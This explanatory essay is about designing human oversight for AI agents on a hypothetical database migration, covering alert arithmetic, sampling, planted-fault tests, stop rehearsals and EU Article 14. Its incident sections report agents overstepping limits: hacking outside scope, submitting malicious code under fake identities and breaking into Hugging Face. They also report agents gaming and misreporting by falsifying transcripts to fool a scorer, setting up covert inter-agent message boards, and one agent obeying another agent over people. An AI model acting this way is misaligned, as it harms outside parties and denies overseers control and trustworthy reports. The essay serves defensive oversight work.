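In this alternative, which control engineers call event-triggered control, a controller acts only when a measured deviation passes a threshold. In *Comparison of Periodic and Event Based Sampling for First-Order Stochastic Systems*, Åström and Bernhardsson (1999) calculated how much this helps in a simple case. Random disturbances push a quantity *x* up and down, and the controller tries to keep it near zero. A periodic controller corrects *x* every *h* units of time. An event-triggered controller waits until *x* reaches a threshold of *d* or −*d*, then resets it to zero.

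In their model, *x* takes *d*² units of time on average to reach the threshold. If *d*² equals *h*, both controllers make the same number of corrections on average, but their errors differ:

| Controller | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Event-triggered, resets *x* to zero | *h*/6 |
| Periodic, resets *x* to zero | *h*/2 |
| Periodic, applies a steady correction until the next check | (3 + √3)*h*/6, or about 0.79*h* |

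A periodic controller therefore has to act three times as often as a triggered one to keep the error equally small, or 4.7 times as often if it can't reset *x* instantly. By analogy, if an engineer responded to triggers once an hour on average, fixed check-ins might have to happen every 13 to 20 minutes to work as well. The analogy is loose, because *x* is a single number that the controller can always measure and correct perfectly.

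The software has to check the agent much more often than it calls a person. Suppose the threshold is set so that it calls someone once every two hours. Åström and Bernhardsson's formula gives an error less than 1% above the ideal if the software checks after every 12-second action, but 45% above the ideal if it checks only at the end of each 12-minute sub-task.

A trigger responds only to what the software measures. Blank addresses would never set off a trigger based on row counts, and a crashed monitor sends no alerts, just like a working one that has found no problems. The engineer should therefore keep a few fixed check-ins, perhaps every two hours, to confirm that the monitor still works and to look at things it doesn't measure. Fixed check-ins also come at convenient times, whereas after every unexpected call the engineer needs time to work out what the agent has been doing.

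### Usable triggers

Five triggers would suit the migration:

| Trigger | Threshold in the migration | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Changed plan | Any change that needs fresh approval | A change the agent makes without recording it |
| Irreversible step | Every such step | A step that nobody listed as irreversible |
| Rising cost | A sub-task takes twice its usual 12 minutes | A harmful action that is quick and cheap |
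| Repeated blocks | Three blocked actions in a row | A permitted action with the same harmful effect |
| The agent's own uncertainty | Any question whose answer would change the plan | A mistake the agent is confident about |

A threshold has to leave time for the engineer to respond. A sub-task that has run for 24 minutes has taken about 120 actions. If the engineer then needs ten minutes to respond, the agent takes another 50, for a total of 170, which is within the 300 actions the company is willing to redo.

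Auto mode in Claude Code already covers some of these triggers. According to Anthropic's documentation, a user can also write "ask" rules for particular actions. Claude Code applies these rules before the automatic check, so it still prompts the user for those actions. An "ask" rule is better for the deletion because it doesn't depend on a model's judgement.

### Anthropic's study of agents in use

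Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how often agents and people stop the work. It used data from Claude Code, where Anthropic can follow a session from start to finish, and a sample of 998,481 single actions by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models.

The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts. The length exceeded by only one turn in 1,000 rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. The rise was smooth across releases of new models, so Anthropic suspects that users' growing trust and more ambitious tasks contributed to it. An eight-hour migration without a stop would run far longer than nearly all these turns.

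Experienced users approved more actions automatically but also interrupted more often. People with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%. New users interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, and experienced users in about 9%. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to monitoring the agent and stepping in when necessary.

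This is plausible, but there are other explanations. A user who must approve each action can stop a bad one by refusing it, so some of the extra interruptions may replace refusals. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more correction, as Anthropic acknowledges. The figures also can't show whether people interrupted at the right moments.

Claude asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and on the most complex tasks it asked more than twice as often as on the simplest. The most common reasons were:

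| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or tell it something it didn't know | 32% |
| To collect test results or clues to a problem | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
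| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only 11% of Claude's stops were requests for approval, so most of its questions were about how to do the job rather than whether an action was safe. Anthropic also warns that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. An agent's questions therefore can't replace a fixed rule to stop before the deletion.

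Among the customers' agents, about 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, a job of 2,400 actions would include about 19 irreversible ones. Reviewing each for five minutes would take about 95 minutes, which one person could manage if software reliably identified them. About 80% of actions came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, and 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way. Human involvement fell from 87% of actions on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex.

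These figures cover only one company's models, and nearly half the customers' actions were in software engineering. Claude did the classifying, and it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true shares are probably lower. Anthropic couldn't link the customers' actions into sessions, see reviews that happened later or always distinguish real actions from tests. Agents that take many actions also count for more in the sample.

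### Newer figures

The data in the February study ended early in 2026, before auto mode became the default. Vorwerck reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the earlier default. Much of that increase probably comes from removing approval prompts, so turns aren't necessarily nine times longer.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 interactive sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. People made about 70% of the planning decisions but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the work. Each prompt led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. When Claude made most of the planning decisions, the average rose to about 16. Even so, people in these sessions gave new instructions far more often than the engineer in the migration would.

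*Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (Nadi, 2026) examined 7,581 code changes proposed by GitHub's agent, Copilot, and found no human intervention in 58% of them. Some people may have read a change carefully and found nothing to correct, so the share that nobody reviewed may be lower. Where people did intervene, the median was two rounds of exchange with the agent. Most of the agent's work came before the first intervention, which is late for questioning a plan.

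*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 10% of Codex users run at least three agents at once at some point each week. When several agents stop for the same person, someone has to decide which question to answer first.

### Which questions to ask and answer first

Wang, Liu and Wang modelled this problem in *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (October 2026). Each agent is missing one piece of information for its task, such as the latest acceptable delivery date for a purchase. In each period, the agent can search old records for the answer or do work that doesn't depend on it. It can also send the person a question, keep working or searching while it waits, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer. The person is available in only some periods and answers at most one question in each. The aim is to minimise the total cost of delays, searches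 and questions.

A failed search makes the next one less promising. Let *p* be the chance that the records contain the answer and *α* the chance that one search finds it if they do. After *k* failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is:

*q(k) = pα(1 − α)^k / (1 − p + p(1 − α)^k)*

With *p* at 0.6 and *α* at 0.5, the first search has a 30% chance of success, but after four failures the chance that the next search succeeds falls to about 4%.

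Suppose an agent has asked its question and has no other work. While the person is unavailable, searching again is worthwhile if:

*q(k) × (η + w/a) > c*

Here *c* is the cost of a search, *η* is the cost of the person's answer, *w* is the cost of each period of delay, and *a* is the chance that the person is available in a given period. A successful search avoids the cost of the person's answer and of an average wait of 1/*a* periods. If *η* and *w* are 1, *a* is 0.5 and *c* is 0.1, the agent should stop searching after five failed searches.

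An agent with other work to do can be better off asking a person sooner, because it can do that work while it waits for an answer. A company that judged its agents only by how rarely they asked questions would discourage them from asking early.

The obvious way to order the questions is to score each one by its urgency and the chance of finding the answer elsewhere. Wang and colleagues prove that no such score is always optimal, because the best order depends on which other questions are waiting. Their example has three tasks:

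| Task | Cost of each period of delay | Chance that the records contain the answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 75% |
| B | 1 | 10% |
| C | 0.5 | None |

The person is always available, and one search finds the answer if the records contain it. A search costs 0.01, and a question to the person costs 0.10, including the answer.

If only A and B are waiting, the person should answer A first. The first period costs 5 for the delays, 0.10 for A's question and 0.01 for B's search, or 5.11 in total. B's search fails 90% of the time, and a failure adds 1.10 for another period of delay and a question. The expected total cost is 5.11 + 0.9 × 1.10 = 6.10, compared with 6.135 for answering B first.

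When C joins the queue, the better order reverses. Answering B first now gives the lower figure, 7.36 compared with 7.65 for answering A first. A's own search will probably succeed while the person answers B, which leaves the person free for C. If the person answers A first, B's search will probably fail, and both B and C will have to wait. Nothing about A or B has changed, so a score based on each task alone would give the wrong order in one of the two cases.

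Wang and colleagues propose a policy that estimates the cost of each task on its own, then adds the extra cost from each pair of tasks sharing one person. They tested it on 864 synthetic sets of three or four tasks. On average, the policy cost 18% less than always asking about the most urgent task, 29% less than having each agent search once before asking, and 31% less than asking in random order. Its average cost was within 0.07% of the optimum.

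A simpler policy that weighed each task's costs but ignored the queue achieved most of that saving, costing only about 1% more than the pairwise policy. The difference grew to 12% with 48 tasks, so comparing pairs matters mainly for someone with many agents. In a smaller trial, language-model agents chose suppliers and a script played the person. The pairwise policy saved an average of 11% over the simpler one when the person was rarely available and searching was expensive, but results varied widely between runs. It saved nothing when searching was expensive but the person was always available.

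In the model, every answer and every successful search is correct, and the agent always identifies the information it lacks and never guesses. An agent that wrongly assumes the new database accepts old addresses won't queue a question about it, so the engineer has to find that kind of mistake through the other triggers or by inspecting the work.

### The arithmetic of alarms

An automatic check can flag a problem the agent has missed, but it also flags some harmless actions. Suppose three of the migration's 2,400 actions are harmful. Suppose also that the check catches 89% of harmful actions, as auto mode did in the planted-command study, and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones.

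| | Actions | Share flagged | Expected alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 3 | 89% | 2.7 |
| Harmless | 2,397 | 1% | 24.0 |
| Total | 2,400 | | 26.6 |

The engineer gets about 27 alarms, of which one in ten is real. Checking them at five minutes each takes 133 minutes. This is still much better than reviewing every action, since only one in 800 is harmful. But with so many false alarms, the engineer could get into the habit of dismissing them.

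A better catch rate would hardly change the proportion of alarms that are real, because even a check that caught every problem would add only 0.3 real alarms. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.11%.

The total also varies. If false alarms were independent, roughly one job in 20 would produce 35 or more, which would take almost three hours to answer. In practice, they may come in clusters, because one unusual table can cause the same false alarm for every batch. If the agent did nothing while it waited for each answer, even 27 alarms would stretch the eight-hour job to more than ten hours. The agent should therefore keep working on tables that the alarm doesn't affect.

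The 1% false-alarm rate is an assumption, and auto mode's rate was only 0.4% in Anthropic's earlier tests. In the same tests, auto mode missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data and 17% of the real cases of overstepping (gu-log, 2026). A company therefore needs a separate catch rate for each kind of harm it worries about. It also shouldn't combine the 0.4% with the 89% from the planted-command study, because they come from different tests.

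### The final review budget

The alarms affect how many sub-task choices the engineer can review within the 70% limit of 336 minutes. The second column uses the 0.4% and 17% from Anthropic's earlier tests, which would produce about 12 alarms.

| Work during the eight-hour job | With 27 alarms | With 12 alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Four plan decisions | 120 minutes | 120 minutes |
| Alarms | 133 minutes | 60 minutes |
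| Sub-task choices, at five minutes each | 80 minutes, for 16 of the 40 | 155 minutes, for 31 of the 40 |
| Total | 333 minutes (69%) | 335 minutes (70%) |

This budget leaves out the 30-minute review before the deletion. The company doesn't have to delete the old database on the day of the job, so the engineer can do that review the next morning. Doing the review the same day would reduce the 16 sub-task choices to 10.

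The engineer will also need an expected 47 minutes for repeat plan reviews. With 27 alarms, that would leave time for only seven sub-task choices, or three careful inspections of 10.8 minutes each. With 12 alarms, the engineer could still do the ten careful inspections in the original assignment, but would have no time for the agent's own questions. If a trial run produces closer to 27 alarms, the company should reduce the false ones or give the engineer help before the real job starts.

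The check with fewer false alarms would let through more harmful actions, an average of 0.51 per job instead of 0.33. A person who inspects the agent's work afterwards may find them.

### Inspecting a sample afterwards

Suppose one of the 40 sub-tasks is faulty and the engineer inspects 16 at random. The sample has a 40% chance of including the faulty one. If the engineer spots half of the faults they look at, the chance of finding it is:

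*16/40 × 0.5 = 20%*

A clean sample is therefore weak evidence that none of the sub-tasks is faulty. If the engineer thought beforehand that there was a 10% chance of one faulty sub-task, finding no faults in the sample would lower that chance only to about 8%. Sampling is better at catching common faults. If four of the 40 sub-tasks were faulty, the engineer would have a 60% chance of finding at least one.

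Choosing the sample by risk can help considerably. Suppose ten sub-tasks look risky because they converted data, needed several attempts or set off alarms. The engineer inspects all ten and picks six of the other 30 at random. The result depends on how well the signs of risk predict where the fault is:

| Chance that the fault is in the risky ten | Chance that the sample includes it | Chance of finding it |
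|---|---|---|
| 70% | 76% | 38% |
| 25%, the same as for any ten sub-tasks | 40% | 20% |
| 10% | 28% | 14% |

Reliable signs of risk nearly double the chance of finding the fault, but misleading signs make the sample worse than a random one. Over several jobs, the six random picks help the company learn whether its signs of risk are reliable. The engineer should also prioritize sub-tasks where a fault would do the most harm, such as billing addresses, even if faults are no more likely there. If the engineer finds a fault, they should inspect every sub-task that used the same method.

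Reviewers should not rely on the agent's summary of its work, either to choose a sample or to inspect it. Pipeline Mag's *The Coding Agent's Self-Report Covers One Action in Eleven* (2026) reports on Obada Kraishan and Kulsawasd Jitkajornwanich's study of 5,851 coding sessions. The agents' closing summaries mentioned about one action in 11, and someone who read only the summary could recover about a fifth of the full log. The summaries also drifted back towards the original plan, most strongly in sessions where the agent had abandoned it. The study's validation check failed, so the researchers call the summaries thin but not false.

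In the migration, a summary might describe the billing addresses as copied according to plan but omit that the agent stopped converting them halfway through, so the engineer would do better to compare some of the copied records with the originals.

Most of this inspection can also wait until after the job. The old database remains recoverable for seven days, so the engineer could inspect the other 24 sub-tasks during the following week, which would take another two hours. This would raise the chance of finding the single fault from 20% to 50%. The engineer would then have inspected all 40 sub-tasks, so to raise the chance further, the company would need to improve how the engineer inspects each one.

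## Test the oversight arrangement and look for the ways it fails

Every kind of decision in the migration now has a check, but the company has only estimated how well the checks work. It can measure this by planting faults and counting how many the engineer and the software catch. Real faults are a poor substitute, because nobody knows how many went unnoticed.

### Plant faults at each layer

A planted fault should look like something the agent might do, and it should cause no damage if everyone misses it. The engineer's colleague can prepare the faults on a test copy and point any delete command at a decoy database.

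| Layer | Planted fault | What should catch it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | A copied batch contains 20 blank addresses | The software that compares contents | Before the agent marks the batch complete |
| Sub-task choice | The agent skips a table that it has wrongly labelled as temporary | The engineer's inspection | Before the server erases the old database |
| Plan decision | The plan leaves out the final copy of customers' edits | The engineer's review | Before the engineer approves the plan |
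| Deletion | The agent asks to delete although the comparison lists 300 unmatched records | The engineer's check of the copy | Before the engineer approves the deletion |

For each fault, the colleague records whether the check caught it and the time to intervention, measured from when the fault first appears to when a correction takes effect. A late catch counts as a miss, however good the diagnosis was. For example, the check fails if the engineer has 18 minutes to respond to missing records but restarts the copy after 20. The test also needs some harmless items so that the company can count false alarms.

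The engineer inspects only about ten of the 40 sub-tasks, so the test needs to measure the engineer's inspections separately from the whole arrangement. Faults planted in those ten show how well the engineer inspects. To measure the whole arrangement, the faults have to be planted at random among all 40, and even a perfect inspector would catch only about a quarter of them.

The first round can be on a quiet day, to find out whether the engineer recognises the faults at all. The second should be during ordinary work, with the usual alarms and questions, and with some faults arriving late in the day or at a weekend. If the engineer does well in the first round but badly in the second, a lighter load will probably help more than training. Several faults in one day would put the engineer on alert, so the colleague should spread them over weeks. Staff should know that the company plants faults,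 but not when it will do so.

### How many faults to plant

Suppose the company wants to show that a check catches at least 90% of faults. A check that catches exactly 90% has a 0.9^*n* chance of catching *n* faults in a row, which is 5.2% for 28 faults and 4.7% for 29. If the true rate were 90% or lower, the check would catch all 29 faults less than 5% of the time, so catching all 29 shows a rate of at least 90% with 95% confidence.

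| Faults planted, all caught | Lowest catch rate shown with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

If the check misses one of the 29 planted faults, the catch rate the company can demonstrate falls to about 85%. To demonstrate 90% with one miss, it has to plant 46 faults, and with two misses it has to plant 61. It must choose the number beforehand, because adding faults after a miss makes the test easier to pass. If the company plans for 29, sees one miss and then adds another 17, a check with a true catch rate of 90% has a 7.2% probability of passing instead of 4.7%.

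The test is also hard to pass. An engineer who catches 95% of faults has only a 23% chance of catching all 29, so failing the test doesn't prove that an engineer's catch rate is below 90%.

Testing the software on 299 faulty batches at 12 seconds each takes only an hour. Testing the engineer on 29 faulty plans at 30 minutes each takes 14.5 hours, and since a migration has only four plan decisions, planting one fault per migration would require 29 migrations. Most companies will have to pool results from several engineers and jobs, or settle for a weaker claim.

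The calculation assumes that each planted fault is an independent sample of the faults that matter. Planting the same blank addresses 29 times tests only whether the engineer catches blank addresses, and planting more faults can't show how the engineer would handle a kind that nobody thought to plant.

### What an approval record doesn't prove

A record of approvals can't replace this test, because two reviewers with the same approval rate can stop very different numbers of harmful requests. Suppose each reviewer sees 1,000 requests, 30 of them harmful, and approves 97%. One refuses exactly the 30 harmful requests, while the other refuses 30 at random and so stops about one harmful request.

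A reviewer's presence is even weaker evidence that oversight works. Mitchell and colleagues point out that developers and policymakers rarely ask whether effective oversight is possible in a given system. Guidelines and on-screen messages tell users to "double-check" the agent's work, but users mostly lack the tools to do so.

### Rehearse a full stop

A stop is complete when nothing the agent started can still change the data. Closing the agent's window may leave its helpers, scheduled programs and passwords working. A rehearsal on a test copy could go like this:

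1. Someone other than the usual engineer gives the order to stop while the agent is halfway through a batch.
2. The database records the time of the last change.
3. A colleague tries the agent's password and looks for programs that it left running.
4. The engineer restarts the job and checks for missing or duplicate records.

If the last change comes four minutes after the order to stop, the agent has taken another 20 actions at its usual pace, or 200 during a burst of 50 a minute. The company will redo at most 300 actions, so at burst speed the stop has to finish within six minutes. The company should repeat the rehearsal during the switch-over between databases, when stopping is hardest.

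By the same calculation, one successful rehearsal shows only that the stop works at least 5% of the time. Repeating the rehearsal after every change to the agent's permissions or software would give better evidence and reveal whether the change had broken the stop.

### The AI Security Institute's incident

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, had an unplanned test of its own oversight in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking challenge that the institute ran 122 times with seven models. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the scope of the test, aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

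In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to push for its acceptance. A human maintainer rejected the code.

The agents acted between 25 and 28 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff began reading the agent's activity within minutes and ended every run within an hour of the alert. Detection therefore took up to three days. An agent working at the migration agent's pace would take 21,600 actions in three days, and up to 300 more in the hour before the runs ended.

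The earliest failures were in decisions that people had plenty of time to review. AISI had judged open internet access acceptable for older models and didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive outsiders. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that the challenge had no permitted solution, although it also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions. The next failure was in monitoring, because AISI had general security software but nothing designed to watch the test as it ran. A dedicated monitor might have flagged or blocked the actions sooner.

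The code could do nothing until the maintainer accepted it. The maintainer knew the project, could read the proposed change and had the power to refuse it. The engineer reviewing the deletion is in a similar position, as long as the agent waits. But one refusal doesn't show how often reviewers would catch a problem. AISI found no resulting harm, but it warns that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

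### The break-in at Hugging Face

The same month, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and the June alert comes from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

| Date | Event | Who noticed |
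|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents leave one another messages in an internal software store and reach the internet without permission | An OpenAI team, but the leaders of the July response didn't know about the message board |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, which responders trace to agents | On-call staff, who let the test continue |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI opens a security incident; it later rebuilds the store and resumes testing | OpenAI's security team, which doesn't grasp what the messages mean |
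| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board | No recorded alert |
| 10 to 13 July | Agents use exposed passwords and security flaws to enter Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face |
| 19 July | An alert reports unusual account activity inside OpenAI | OpenAI, which starts to stop the tests |
| 20 July | The two companies compare evidence | OpenAI, which links its agents to the break-in |

The agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. OpenAI's alert came eight days later, and OpenAI linked the activity to its own agents a day after that. Detection took almost eight weeks from the first sign in late May. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* adds that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer, unaware that its own agents were involved.

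Hugging Face, the victim, detected the intrusion sooner. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, dates the detection to "earlier this week", which is within five days of the first command. Software that uses a language model to sort security alerts had flagged the intrusion. The agents had spread through the company's systems over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches someone within minutes on any day.

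Once inside, the agents went from a single process to administrator-level access in several groups of machines in under 13 hours, which left little time for a person to respond. But OpenAI's on-call staff had seen a warning 13 days before the break-in began, early enough to stop the test. They needed to understand the alert better, or to have a rule that unauthorised communication between agents always stops the run. Planting a similar alert would show whether on-call staff know when to stop a test.

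The choice of tasks was another slow decision that went wrong. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% were among those 198. A person could have removed them beforehand or given the agents an acceptable way to give up.

Stopping all the agents was slow too. OpenAI began ending the tests shortly after the alert on 19 July and reported by 23 July that it had shut down everything using the main model and closely related models. It then found one more version running and shut that down on 29 July, ten days after the alert. A stop rehearsal therefore needs a complete list of running copies, and someone should look for copies missing from it.

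Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated how the agents behaved. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had used the board, and about 700 had joined the attack. The investigation focused on 7 to 13 July and left out OpenAI's handling of the incident, so it doesn't confirm OpenAI's account of how the company detected the agents. OpenAI reports that it worked with outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its understanding of the incident.

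Wijk and colleagues also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts they examined to show a different command from the one that ran. The changes were small and seemed aimed at the automatic scorer rather than at people. The changes would still mislead a person who relied on the transcript, so a planted-fault test should include a log that disagrees with the database.

OpenAI describes an agent that paused because running code on Hugging Face's systems seemed unauthorised. Its question went to another agent instead of a person, and that agent told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline. The company running the migration can test for this by sending a false approval from another agent's account and checking that the deletion stays blocked.

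### Harm from many acceptable actions

The first message on OpenAI's internal store, on 12 May, was a request for a missing file. A reviewer who saw only that message would have had little reason to stop anything. The harm came later, from how hundreds of agents used the channel.

Agents' combined actions can cause harm even if each agent obeys its rules. Suppose six agents may each use up to 20% of a shared customer database's capacity. If all six use their full share, they need 120%, and the database fails. Or suppose the migration agent correctly marks the old database for deletion, while an agent that controls storage costs correctly removes backups of databases marked for deletion. The company then cannot recover its data, and someone reviewing either agent alone would find nothing wrong.

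Testing every combination of agents soon becomes impractical, since ten agents form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three. A limit on the shared resource is easier to enforce because it applies whichever agents use it. In these examples, software would cap the total load on the database and block the deletion of the last recoverable copy. One named person should also be responsible for each shared resource and see a log of what all the agents do to it. A colleague can test this by planting two changes that are acceptable separately but not together.

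Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings by who can impose such limits. If one organisation governs all the agents, it can cap the total load. If several organisations share an agreed set of rules, they have to negotiate the cap. If agents meet on the open internet with no common authority, a company may have nobody to negotiate with. The Hugging Face break-in crossed company boundaries, and OpenAI recognised its agents' part in it only after both companies found the same stolen passwords and the same outside account in their records.

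### Reviewers who lose their skill

An oversight arrangement that passes every test this year may fail in two years because the engineer's skills have declined. Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" describes how operators lose skills they stop using, so an engineer who no longer moves data by hand will gradually get worse at spotting a bad copy.

Mitchell and colleagues describe two groups at particular risk. Beginners who learn a job with an agent may never acquire the skill. Experts tend to rely too much on the agent when they work just outside their own field, such as when an experienced programmer uses an unfamiliar language. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that, because developers often train models on people's responses, careless approvals could reinforce the behaviour that the reviewer should have stopped.

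Under the proposed remedies, developers would build in pauses at important points and displays that help people regain their understanding of what the agent is doing, during and after a run. Companies that use agents would teach reviewers to recognise fatigue, rotate them before their attention fades and give them regular practice in the underlying work. These proposals are reasonable, but they come from a position paper that draws on earlier research and doesn't show how well they work for people who supervise agents.

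For the migration, practice could mean copying one table by hand every three months and diagnosing a planted fault with the agent switched off. The company can then track the engineer's speed and catch rate, but a gradual decline is hard to detect with small tests. An engineer who catches 90% of faults has a 35% chance of catching all ten in a set, and one who has slipped to 80% still has an 11% chance. Over a year of four such sets, the first would catch 36 faults on average and the second 32. Because that difference is small, the company shouldn't wait for the figures to fall before starting rotation and practice.

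### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. These include systems used in fields such as employment, education, migration and access to essential services, and AI built into some regulated products. An agent that ranks job applicants would probably count as high-risk, but one that moves customer records probably wouldn't.

The requirement doesn't apply yet. It was due to start on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, but a few days before that date an amending law postponed it. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to those built into products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

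The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires a design that people can oversee effectively while the system is in use. The measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and its context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults
- stay aware of the tendency to trust its output too much
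- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it in a safe state

A company might argue that reviewing only the slow decisions satisfies this requirement. Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each action, and it lets the measures vary with the risk. Where lawmakers wanted people to confirm individual results, they said so. For remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, at least two competent people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions in areas such as policing and border control. Baum and colleagues also argue that rules set in advance are compatible with Article 14, which supports this reading.

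However, the article requires oversight during use, and approving a plan beforehand doesn't reveal faults that appear later. People must be able to monitor the system and stop it, neither of which is part of plan review. They must also be able to override or reverse its output "in any particular situation". If an agent causes permanent harm in a second, its supervisor can't reverse it afterwards.

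The second reading fits the text better, so plan review alone would probably fall short. The case is much stronger for plan review combined with automatic limits, alerts that reach a person, time to reverse serious actions and a working way to stop the agent. These duties don't apply yet, so no authority has enforced them, and it is still unknown how strictly regulators will read "effectively". The article also concerns what people are able to do, not how often they succeed. Still, a company that has measured its catch rate and how long a full stop takes would have better evidence of effective oversight than one that can only name the person in charge.
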